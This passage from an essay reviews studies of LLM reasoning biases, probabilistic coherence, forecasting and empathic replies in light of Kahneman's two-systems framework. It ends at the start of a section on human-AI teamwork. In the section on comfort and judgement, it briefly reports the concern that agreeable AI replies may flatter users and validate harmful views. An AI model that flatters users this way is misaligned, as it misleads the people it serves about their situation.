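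In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, a group led from IBM, drew "a very loose parallel" between the two systems and two kinds of AI. They compared machine learning to System 1, because both build imprecise models from experience and both handle seeing and reading, and they compared older AI methods based on logic, search and planning to System 2. They also described where the parallel fails. A person's System 1 has common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, which they thought machine learning lacked. A person's System 2 handles one thing at a time, and they asked whether engineers should copy this or treat it as a bug. Like Kahneman, they regarded the two systems as metaphors.

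Other researchers have designed systems around the parallel. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, combined neural learning for System 1 with symbolic search for System 2 and tested the system on grid puzzles that most people find easy. It solved 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles, although it did much better on simplified versions. Resembling Kahneman's scheme did not make the system a strong reasoner, whatever its merits as a model of the mind.

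Some machines combine something like intuition with calculation. Kahneman saw System 1 intuition in AlphaGo, whose neural networks suggested promising moves, but AlphaGo also searched several turns ahead from those moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on game-playing AI, relates learning to System 1 and planning to System 2, so AlphaGo would have elements of both. It adds that nobody knows how similar the machine's processes are to a human player's.

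### Trick questions for language models

Once LLMs could answer questions in plain English, researchers could give them the puzzles that psychologists give to students. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 of these puzzles. Fifty had the form of the bat-and-ball problem. Another fifty were modeled on a puzzle in which five machines make five widgets in five minutes, which tempts people to think that 100 machines need 100 minutes to make 100 widgets. The rest involved something that keeps doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, many people think the cave is half full after 30 days, but the answer is 59.

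The team used new versions of the puzzles because the originals and their solutions had probably been in the models' training text. They gave the same puzzles to 500 people recruited online, then dropped 45 who admitted using a language model or some other outside help. The results for the puzzles were:

| | Correct | Fell for the trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (the text-davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% |
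| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models rarely gave the intuitive but wrong answer because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". As the models grew, they began to make the same mistakes as people, and GPT-3 made them more often than people did. The mistakes largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

Particular wordings set off GPT-3's wrong answers, as they do in people, so weak arithmetic was not the cause. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed these wordings from the questions. Without the phrase "more than", GPT-3 answered every question of the bat-and-ball type correctly, and without "doubles" or "triples" it got 98% of the third type right. The reworded questions are easier, so the test does not show that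 GPT-3 could have solved the originals.

Hagendorff and colleagues next tested whether writing out steps improves the models' answers. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its trap answers fell from 80% to 29%. But other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up the algebra badly. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right, compared with 95% when it could write out its steps, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. The later models could therefore avoid most of the traps without writing out their reasoning, which the researchers attributed to well-developed intuition.

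This intuition might be little more than familiarity with the puzzles. GPT-3 went from 2% to 92% on the widget type after seeing two solved examples, but the answer to these puzzles is always the time stated in the question, so copying that number is enough. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that some models may have met enough similar puzzles in training to solve them "from memory". But they also used 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as one asking how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. These questions differ too much for one trick to work on all of them, and ChatGPT-4 spotted the error in 88%, against 18% for GPT-3.

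A machine's familiarity with published puzzles makes them a poor test of its deliberation, but not of its intuition if Simon was right that expert intuition is recognition.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Premise 2 also includes the claim that machines calculate probabilities. Researchers can test part of this claim without knowing the correct answers, by asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent.

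*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, with 553 Americans from an earlier study done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had made 78 estimates, such as how likely Donald Trump was to win Ohio, or to win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5 once for each person, telling it to answer as someone of that person's age, gender, education and home state. People broke the conjunction rule, which the Linda problem tests, in 58.5% of the relevant judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.

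The difference was even larger for complements, pairs of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. When people estimated Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning the same state, the two numbers added up to 25 points more or less than 100% on average, while GPT-5's almost always added up to exactly 100%. But GPT-5 could see its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its estimate for Trump was still in view when it estimated Biden's chances. Later questions about pairs of states pushed those answers out of view, and GPT-5 made its conjunction errors on those questions. The seven-question window may not fully explain this pattern, because GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states also added up to almost exactly 100%.

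Models may also use probability words more consistently than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the percentages that human respondents and 19 LLMs attach to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' percentages for opposite words came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

Results are worse when each question goes to the model in a separate request. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels, such as whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers asked whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not. One of the systems, the LLM Qwen3.8-27B, had its written reasoning switched off, so it had to answer at once. The researchers took its probabilities that the label did and did not apply from the first word of each answer, and the sum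 of the two differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" was the more likely answer to both questions.

They then asked the same model to write down its probabilities as numbers. The average error fell to 0.12, and the errors now leaned the other way, towards "yes" to both. This makes it hard to say what probability the model gives to a claim, because the answer depends on how it is measured.

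Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Its developer advertises it as a "System One" model trained for decisions. Jev missed by only 0.064 on the paired questions, but its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people, whose estimates add up to about 1 for two alternatives but to more than 1 for three or more.

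The evidence on base rates is thinner. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a 2019 human experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model estimates how likely a man or a woman is to be a doctor, before and after learning that the person performed surgery, and how likely doctors and nurses are to perform surgery. Bayes' rule then gives the answer that the model's own estimates imply. The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to the human study's finding that people let base rates guide their own judgement of such cases but criticise others for doing the same. So judgement can go wrong in ways other than neglecting the base rate, as people did with the cabs.

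### What longer reasoning does for coherence

The models that Li and colleagues tested did not deliberate. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, published in October, tested seven recent models that did. In one type of question, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and some careless, and the model has to work out which is which from their past records. Potash asked in separate requests how likely the plant was to close, how likely a particular newspaper was to be careful, and how likely the plant was to close if the newspaper was careful and if it was careless. The answers should satisfy

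P(close) = P(careful) × P(close, if careful) + P(careless) × P(close, if careless)

With the correct figures for one such case, this gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the figure its other answers implied. The gaps are in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and near 50% a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
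| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is good enough for many purposes. All seven models were nearly exact on made-up questions that supplied every number. The larger errors came mostly from questions that described the evidence in words such as "usually", or that asked about several linked claims at once.

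Longer reasoning did not make the models' answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote 42 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol without being more coherent. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. A wording that drew more reasoning from a model on the same question did not make its answers more coherent.

The rewording also separated two kinds of failure. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered as the wording changed. This is noise, and averaging several attempts would remove much of it. Gemini's contradictions mostly persisted when the wording changed, and they went in different directions on different questions, so adding or subtracting a constant would not fix them.

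### Why a model can know Bayes' rule and break it

Any of these models can write out Bayes' rule on request and apply it correctly to the cab problem. Their answers to a set of separate questions, taken together, can still violate the rule, because an LLM doesn't compute every number from it as a Bayesian program does. In an LLM, the rule is text that the network can produce, and it affects an answer only if the model uses it while working on that answer.

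*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, explains that each call to a model has its own context, so the axioms of probability alone "do not force their reports to agree." The model doesn't draw its answers from a shared table or compare them with one another. Kahneman found something similar in people, who apply a rule they accept if it comes to mind in time, though a person who contradicts an earlier answer may at least remember giving it.

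One of Potash's questions shows how this happens. A laboratory recorded 300 batteries and noted which of them kept more than 80% of their capacity. The technicians had chosen the charging speed themselves, and had used slow charging mainly on batteries from an older production line, which held up better under it. Of all the batteries charged slowly, 132 out of 196 did well, or 67%. How many would do well if the laboratory charged every battery slowly? The answer has to give each line its proper weight:

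0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

In separate requests, DeepSeek gave the correct share of each line and the correct success rate for each. When asked the question directly, it gave 0.6735, the plain success rate among slowly charged batteries. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Each model answered an easier question than the one Potash asked, which Kahneman and Frederick called attribute substitution. The comparison applies only to the form of the error, and only one of the battery questions produced it.

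Li and colleagues put all ten questions about a text into a single request, but Jev's answers to the paired questions were as incoherent as before. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is developing another remedy, a system called Scientist AI whose training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. A user could also ask a model for the figures in one table and leave the rest to an ordinary program.

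The table would make the answers coherent, though not necessarily more accurate. Potash compared each model's direct answer with one calculated from its answers to the parts. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so the direct answer was more often the better one.

### Forecasts

Coherence would matter little if incoherent models forecast well. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested both coherence and forecasting accuracy on next-day share prices. The researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next return was to land in various ranges. In one case a model put the chance of a small fall at 40.00%, of a small rise at 38.33%, and of one or the other at 81.67%. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

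Someone betting against these numbers could guarantee a profit. With contracts that pay $1, the bettor buys the first two for about 78 cents together and sells the third for about 82 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share price does, so the bettor keeps 3.3 cents. Bookmakers call this a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities allows one only if it is incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. That profit averaged 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

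Small changes to the request had large effects. Adding a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made GPT-OSS-120B's answers more coherent, but telling the model to make the count itself and then apply its judgement made them much less coherent. Irrelevant details that a tireless System 2 would have ignored could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

The models' accuracy varied far less. Andrews and Sarkar used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and the models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who took probabilities from the curve and ignored the stock's recent movements would expect to score about 0.205. This suggests that there was little to predict, as expected for next-day share prices. Even so, the more coherent models tended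 to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Potash found the same pattern within each model, whose answers were further from the truth on questions where they also contradicted each other.

Andrews and Sarkar cite studies from 2024 and 2025 and write that groups of models rival groups of people at forecasting. Matching a group of people is a strong result, since averaging removes much of the group's noise, as it did for Goldberg's 29 psychologists. But averaging helps the models in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single model can replace a firm's best forecaster. A crowd of ordinary forecasters is also easier to match than a crowd of the most skilled.

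### Deliberate reasoning in December 2026

AI systems make these errors in probability although they can now reason at a very high level. By December 2026 they had proved theorems that no one had proved before. A proof may have many steps, and one false step invalidates it. Mathematicians can guard against false steps by writing the proof in a formal language and running it through a program called a proof checker.

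A proof checker does what premise 2 describes. It accepts a line only if the line follows from earlier ones by a rule, and it checks the last line as reliably as the first. But it only verifies an argument that someone or something else supplies. The argument here came from a language model, and no rule guarantees the model's individual steps. Bengio's remark that System 2 needs a good System 1 seems apt, because there are far too many possible constructions to try them all.

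This arrangement suits mathematics because a machine can quickly check whether a proof is valid. No such check exists for an estimate of the chance that a merger will fail. Making that estimate also requires a model to turn verbal evidence into numbers, which is where Potash found the largest contradictions.

### How far the comparison holds

Researchers do not agree on which system an LLM resembles. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) classes a plain LLM as System 1 and reserves System 2 for methods that work step by step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls LLMs such as GPT-4 "quintessential System 2 machines". It compares them with small models that make a single decision, such as whether an email is spam, in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while an LLM typically needs between half a second and five seconds. Each label makes sense for the comparison being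 made. But if "fast" just means faster than the alternative, the labels give us no reason to expect the other properties that Kahneman attached to them.

Effort is even harder to carry over to machines. Kahneman's two-task test doesn't work on an LLM, because two conversations don't compete for attention when the company can run another copy. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens a model writes, since writing them takes time and money. Potash ran Grok on its lowest reasoning setting because the medium setting would have cost about $94. A model doesn't tire, but its owner's budget limits how much it writes, and someone who wants cheap answers can buy a model that does less checking. More tokens don't reliably mean more care, as DeepSeek's long but no more coherent answers show.

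It is also unclear whether the steps a model writes are its reasoning. They contribute to the answer, because the network takes them in again as input, and GPT-3 improved when Hagendorff and colleagues made it write them. But ChatGPT-4 did only slightly worse when it could not write them. The network also leaves no written explanation of how it produced each step, so someone who reads the steps sees only part of the calculation and could mistake it for the whole. Kahneman pointed out that people's accounts of their own reasons can mislead in the same way.

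Several researchers use Kahneman's terms for LLMs but do not treat them as an explanation of how the models work. The 2025 survey notes that people tend to humanise LLMs, which only predict the next token. It suggests that step-by-step answers may be right more often because each small step makes the correct answer a little more probable, an explanation that does not refer to human thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two labels but says LLMs are "not even close to being human." Hagendorff and colleagues write of a model's "intuition" for convenience, and warn that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from a mind.

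Their caution is reasonable, but premise 2 depends on whether a given machine follows the rules it needs to follow, not on whether machines have minds. A buyer can test directly whether a machine follows those rules. An insurer that wants a model to estimate risks could ask it, in separate sessions, for the chance of a claim, the chance of no claim, and the chance of a claim for careful and for careless drivers. It could then check whether the answers are consistent without waiting to see who crashed. Potash put 1,590 such questions to GPT-6.1 Sol for about four dollars.

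## Are people better than machines at empathic judgement?

Those who argue for dividing work between people and machines leave empathic judgements to people because they assume that people make them better. Kahneman predicted that machines would overtake us in emotional intelligence, while Yann LeCun thought we would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Both could be right, because a machine might be better than a nurse at working out what a patient feels and the patient might still want the nurse. Psychologists have since tested both ideas, mostly by asking people and language models to read or write short texts about emotional events.

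### Three things called empathy

What these tests show depends on which kind of empathy they measure. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, give the usual division. Cognitive empathy is understanding how another person sees and experiences a situation, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and empathic concern is wanting to help. Not everyone uses the words this way. The psychologist Mark Davis complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees."

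Understanding someone's feelings, sharing them and wanting to help often occur separately. A confidence trickster understands people without wanting to help them, and a new father may be distressed by his baby's crying without knowing what is wrong. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) therefore advises developers to stop looking for "true" empathy and ask which abilities a given task needs.

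Judging what someone feels or needs mainly takes cognitive empathy, plus enough concern to make the effort. A nurse who wonders whether a silent patient is frightened has to get the answer right. Sharing the patient's fear may help her notice it, but sharing feelings can also distort people's judgement. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1995 experiment in which people broke norms of fairness to benefit someone they empathised with, and other work showing that people empathise more readily with members of their own group. If the nurse also has to decide which of two patients gets the only free bed, her feeling for the one she has been talking to could make her decision worse.

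### Feeling with someone takes effort

Another premise of the argument is that empathy is part of System 1. Some of it is, like the therapy students' sympathy for the charming patient in Kahneman's story. Other psychologists, including Jamil Zaki and Daryl Cameron, say that much of empathy is a choice. On their account, which *Empathy at the Gates* summarises, people approach or avoid empathy according to the burdens and benefits they expect from it. They empathise more with relatives, for instance, because they have more reason to accept the burdens.

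Cameron and his colleagues use a card game called the empathy selection task to test whether people choose to empathise. Participants repeatedly choose between a deck that tells them to feel what a pictured person is feeling and one that tells them only to describe the person. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cameron's participants often avoided empathising when they thought it would be demanding. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy people rated the feeling deck as more effortful than the describing deck (3.23 against 2.35).

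The link between effort and avoidance is less certain. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, participants who rated the feeling deck as more effortful were no less likely to choose it, although the sample was small. Self-reported effort is also weaker evidence than Kahneman's two-task test would provide.

If affective empathy takes effort, people will ration it, much as they ration the checking that would catch the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle. A nurse at the end of a double shift may understand less about the last patient than about the first because she no longer tries. This weakens the case for calling empathy a natural human strength. But the effort may also be part of what makes empathy worth receiving, an argument some psychologists make against empathic machines.

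### Tests of understanding

Huang and Rust expected machines to acquire empathetic intelligence last, but language models already do well on written tests of it. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests ten times each to six LLMs, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, in the winter of 2024–25. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the students, university staff and online workers on whom psychologists had originally validated the tests.

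In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. (The answer is relief.) The table shows the average scores, along with the score that someone would expect from picking answers at random:

| What the test asks | People | LLMs | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| which emotion a person in a short story feels | 60% | 78% | 20% |
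| which two emotions a person in a longer story feels | 67% | 85% | 20% |
| what a person in distress should do | 52% | 78% | 25% |
| what you would think when upset at work | 56% | 86% | 50% |
| what you would do about a colleague's or client's feelings | 45% | 75% | 20% |

Random guessing scores 50% on the fourth test. Each question offers two healthy and two unhealthy thoughts, and the test-taker picks two. Of the six possible pairs, one earns a full point, four earn half a point and one earns nothing, so a random pick earns an average of (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 0.5 points.

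People therefore did barely better than chance on that test, but their scores probably reveal little about their understanding. They had to choose what they would think themselves, for example when a boss criticises them after a success. A woman who knows that she blames herself too much loses marks if she answers honestly. An LLM has no boss and no such habits, and can simply choose the thoughts that psychologists recommend. The first two tests measure cognitive empathy more fairly, because people have to judge what somebody else feels. On those tests the models led by 18 percentage points instead of 30, which is still a large gap.

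The models may have seen some of the questions, since the full question lists for three of the tests are online. But memory is unlikely to explain everything. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found these about as hard as the originals. Another 434 people compared the old and new stories, and the researchers concluded that the model had not merely paraphrased the old ones.

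A more serious limitation is that the person who wrote each story had already noticed everything that matters and put it into words. In a real office, nobody tells you that Alfonso's supervisor was unpleasant, and Alfonso may say how much he will miss her. The judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's review gained more from their extra knowledge when they had to find the cues themselves, so written tests may miss some of what people do well. Schlegel and colleagues call for tests that include conflicting information or require people to infer what is left unsaid. They also warn that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and that the right answer may differ elsewhere.

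One of the test batteries they used has a section on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but they left that section out. They do cite a 2018 article for the claim that software already matched people at recognising emotion in video and sound. That would support Kahneman's remark that AI reads faces better than we do. It doesn't cover the harder part of the nurse's job, which is to interpret a face in light of what she knows about the patient.

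Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, found that LLMs beat people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy but scored well below them on affective empathy. The second result is hard to interpret because psychologists designed these tests for humans, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, and researchers have adapted them only superficially. A model answers questions about sharing feelings by producing text, so a higher score would not show that it felt anything, and the low score is not much evidence that it doesn't.

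### Writing a kind reply

Understanding someone does little to help them unless it is expressed, so most comparisons of people and machines look at what each writes to someone in trouble. In the best-known early comparison, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took questions that the public had posted on a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer them. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions, then asked health professionals to compare its replies with the physicians' without knowing which was which. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, report that the professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 cases and rated its replies more empathic.

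*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* later repeated the comparison with ordinary people as raters and got the same result. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, more encouragement to follow up and more praise for seeking help, and they seemed less hurried. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested newer models on Reddit health questions. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 received fewer negative ratings for empathy than the physicians, though GPT-5 did significantly worse than Gemini.

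However, doctors replying on Reddit are a weak comparison, since they may have two minutes and want only to say whether a rash needs attention. The chatbot's replies were also much longer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a review which found that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain. The raters may have been able to tell which replies came from the chatbot. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, the typical physician's answer had 77 words and the typical chatbot's had 186, and evaluators identified the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time.

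For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies to them from people and from GPT-4. In two of the four experiments, the human replies came from five people trained to answer crisis calls at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto. Across the four experiments, 556 people scored the replies for compassion from 1 to 5 and said which of each pair was better.

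In the larger of the two experiments with crisis responders, 247 raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 and the responders' replies 3.47. Raters who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who did. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the final experiment, raters also scored the replies for understanding, validation and caring. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69).

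These results are clear for short written replies, but the responders had trained for the telephone, where they can pause, ask a question and hear the caller's voice. In this experiment they wrote one message to an invented stranger. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had picked for writing well. This suggests that the task did not draw on their training, so it is weak evidence about who would handle an actual crisis call better.

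People may also feel more empathy than they express in writing. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people offer support in 2,904 text conversations to an LLM describing realistic troubles. The participants reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to express it. Personal feedback from an LLM coach substantially improved their messages without making them all alike. Expressing empathy therefore seems to be partly a technique that people can learn, and a machine that is better at it does not necessarily understand the trouble better.

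Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, attributes the models' skill to averaging. An LLM learns from the consoling words of a great many people and produces something like their average, without any one person's clumsiness. He compares this to a crowd's average guess at a cow's weight, which is closer than most of the individual guesses. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists improved them in the same way. But an average consolation suits common troubles better than unusual ones. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes the likely drawback. Someone who rates a single reply can't notice the template, but someone who has received fifty replies might.

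### What changes when people know

In all of these experiments, the raters read about other people's troubles or invented ones. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) instead asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with and to judge a reply from a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied whether the reply was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions, but labelling a reply as AI made it less effective, whoever wrote it. The effects of the AI's replies and the AI label were similar in size, and people felt equally heard by both sources when the labels were accurate.

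Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants to test how people's judgement of a reply depends on who they think wrote it. In the basic version, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and read a reply. An LLM had written every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that another participant had written theirs. That half found the replies more empathic and supportive than the other half did.

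In one of the studies, with 725 people, the two groups' ratings were about a third of a standard deviation apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time, a person who thinks a human wrote the reply will give a higher rating than a person who thinks an AI did. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger difference, which corresponds to about 63% instead of 60%. So the label matters, but many people rate a reply highly whoever they think wrote it.

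The effect also depends on the kind of empathy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies showing understanding scored almost the same whether they were labelled human or AI. Replies that spoke of sharing the person's feelings or caring about them scored higher when labelled human. People seem much more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them.

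Both groups in Rubin's experiments read words from the same machine, so the label effect can't show whether people or machines are better at empathy. The effect isn't limited to empathy either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read medical advice under different labels. They found it less empathic when the label named an AI, but also less reliable, by about as much. Advice labelled as coming from a doctor using AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. Some of the penalty may be ordinary distrust of software, which could fade as people get used to it.

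Wenger and colleagues changed the question by letting people choose. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the AI had put in more effort. (The human writers were five research assistants who wrote 40 replies each, so this may have been a fair impression.)

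A later study in the series used the better human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments. The AI's lead in the ratings fell to about 0.2 points, and people chose the human deck 62% of the time. Both results suggest that these comparisons depend as much on the human replies as on the machine's. The preference for people was mild, and a quarter of participants in the first study chose the machine in most situations.

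### Does anyone have to feel anything?

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a co-author of Rubin's study, thinks people are right to care about the source. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two reasons, which Tagesson and Stenseke quote. First, we want someone to share our pain or joy, and we lose any sense of that when we know a machine produced the words. Second, human empathy is limited and demanding, so when people give it to us, we learn that we matter to them. She writes that AI "entails no emotional or time cost", and it gives nobody special attention.

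Perry's best evidence comes from a study in which Rubin's team let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, with no reply. A reader who doesn't reply can't display any skill, so these participants must have wanted something other than good empathic writing.

Tagesson and Stenseke are not convinced. They argue that the value of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a mother's empathy is good for a child who doesn't believe in it. Attitudes also change. In an experiment they cite, people led to expect a caring AI found it more empathetic than did those led to expect a manipulative one. As for the effort that empathy takes, they describe a study in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited, and they doubt that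 anyone who received a hug as a result would think it less genuine.

The example of the mother is sound up to a point, but she feels something for her child, and Tagesson and Stenseke concede that an AI may never be able to share a feeling. The experiment on expectations supports Perry as much as it supports them, because it shows that people respond to the motive they believe is there. They propose an AI that devotes itself to one person and treats that person as more important than anyone else. But a company could run another copy for every customer, so the devotion would lack the effort that Perry says gives empathy its value. Perry's claim has a weakness too, because Wenger's participants thought the AI's replies took more effort than the people's, which means that readers cannot reliably tell how much effort went into a reply.

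Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI empathy does people good, leaving aside whether it is real. They point out that viewers become attached to television characters they know are fictional, and that people often tell a machine more because they don't expect it to judge them. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire of strangers or favour one group over another. Recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

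The two camps have since written a review together, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026). They agree that people rate AI's words as more empathic than a person's, rate the same words lower when they think a machine wrote them, and still prefer a person. How much weight that preference deserves remains in dispute.

Perry's argument deserves a good deal of weight when people want company or comfort. A widow who wants her sister to know how she feels won't get that from someone else's better-worded message. But this is a different reason from the one in the division-of-labour argument, which gives empathic work to people because they do it better. Perry's argument also doesn't extend to every judgement about feelings. A hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to be too frightened to ask for help needs an accurate list, and the argument gives it no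 reason to refuse one from a machine.

### Comfort and good judgement

High ratings for compassion would be poor evidence of good judgement even if they came from the people who received the replies. Someone rating replies to Kahneman's charming patient would presumably score a sympathetic student above the teacher who turned him away, although the teacher was right. None of the comparisons of written replies checks the advice against what happened to the person afterwards.

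This matters more for machines because developers often design them to be agreeable. Suppose a man writes that his wife is unreasonable and that he has stopped speaking to her. A reply that validates his anger will probably please him, but a friend who knows them both might tell him to apologise. Thornton worries that an AI has only the information its user supplies and is not critical enough of it. Inzlicht and colleagues, despite their praise, warn that unconditional empathy could encourage self-indulgent or harmful behaviour. They also fear that people who get used to it will find their friends' more grudging sympathy disappointing.

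One of Schlegel's tests is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the models can often recognise when kindness is the wrong response. The test has 20 questions about handling a colleague's or client's feelings. Each of five strategies, which include giving way, compromising, avoiding the conflict and standing firm, is correct in four of them. A test-taker who always gave way would score 20%, while the models scored 75%. But recognising the right response on a multiple-choice test is easier than giving it to an angry user who can end the conversation.

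Researchers know much less about what happens over months. Zhao mentions an earlier survey by her group of people who use AI companions on Character.AI, in which heavier involvement went with lower well-being. But unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Researchers could randomly assign lonely volunteers to talk to an AI, a trained person or neither for six months, then ask the volunteers and their friends how the volunteers were getting on.

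## Do people and machines judge better together?

The conclusion of the division-of-labour argument is that people and machines should work together, and this can succeed even if one partner is worse at everything. A nurse might read patients' feelings less accurately than a program does but still catch some of its mistakes. The direct test is to have a person and a machine do a job together and measure the result.

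Most people hope for complementarity, also called synergy, in which a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone. Many studies test only for augmentation, in which the person does better with the machine than without it. Suppose a radiologist reads 70% of scans correctly alone and 78% with a program's help, while the program alone reads 85% correctly. The program has helped the radiologist, but patients would have done better with the program alone.

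### When two judges beat one

Suppose a radiologist and a program each read 80 of 100 scans correctly, and half of the scans are of children. Two hospitals might get these results:

| Correct readings | Children (50 scans) | Adults (50 scans) | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, radiologist | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Hospital A, program | 35 | 45 | 80 |
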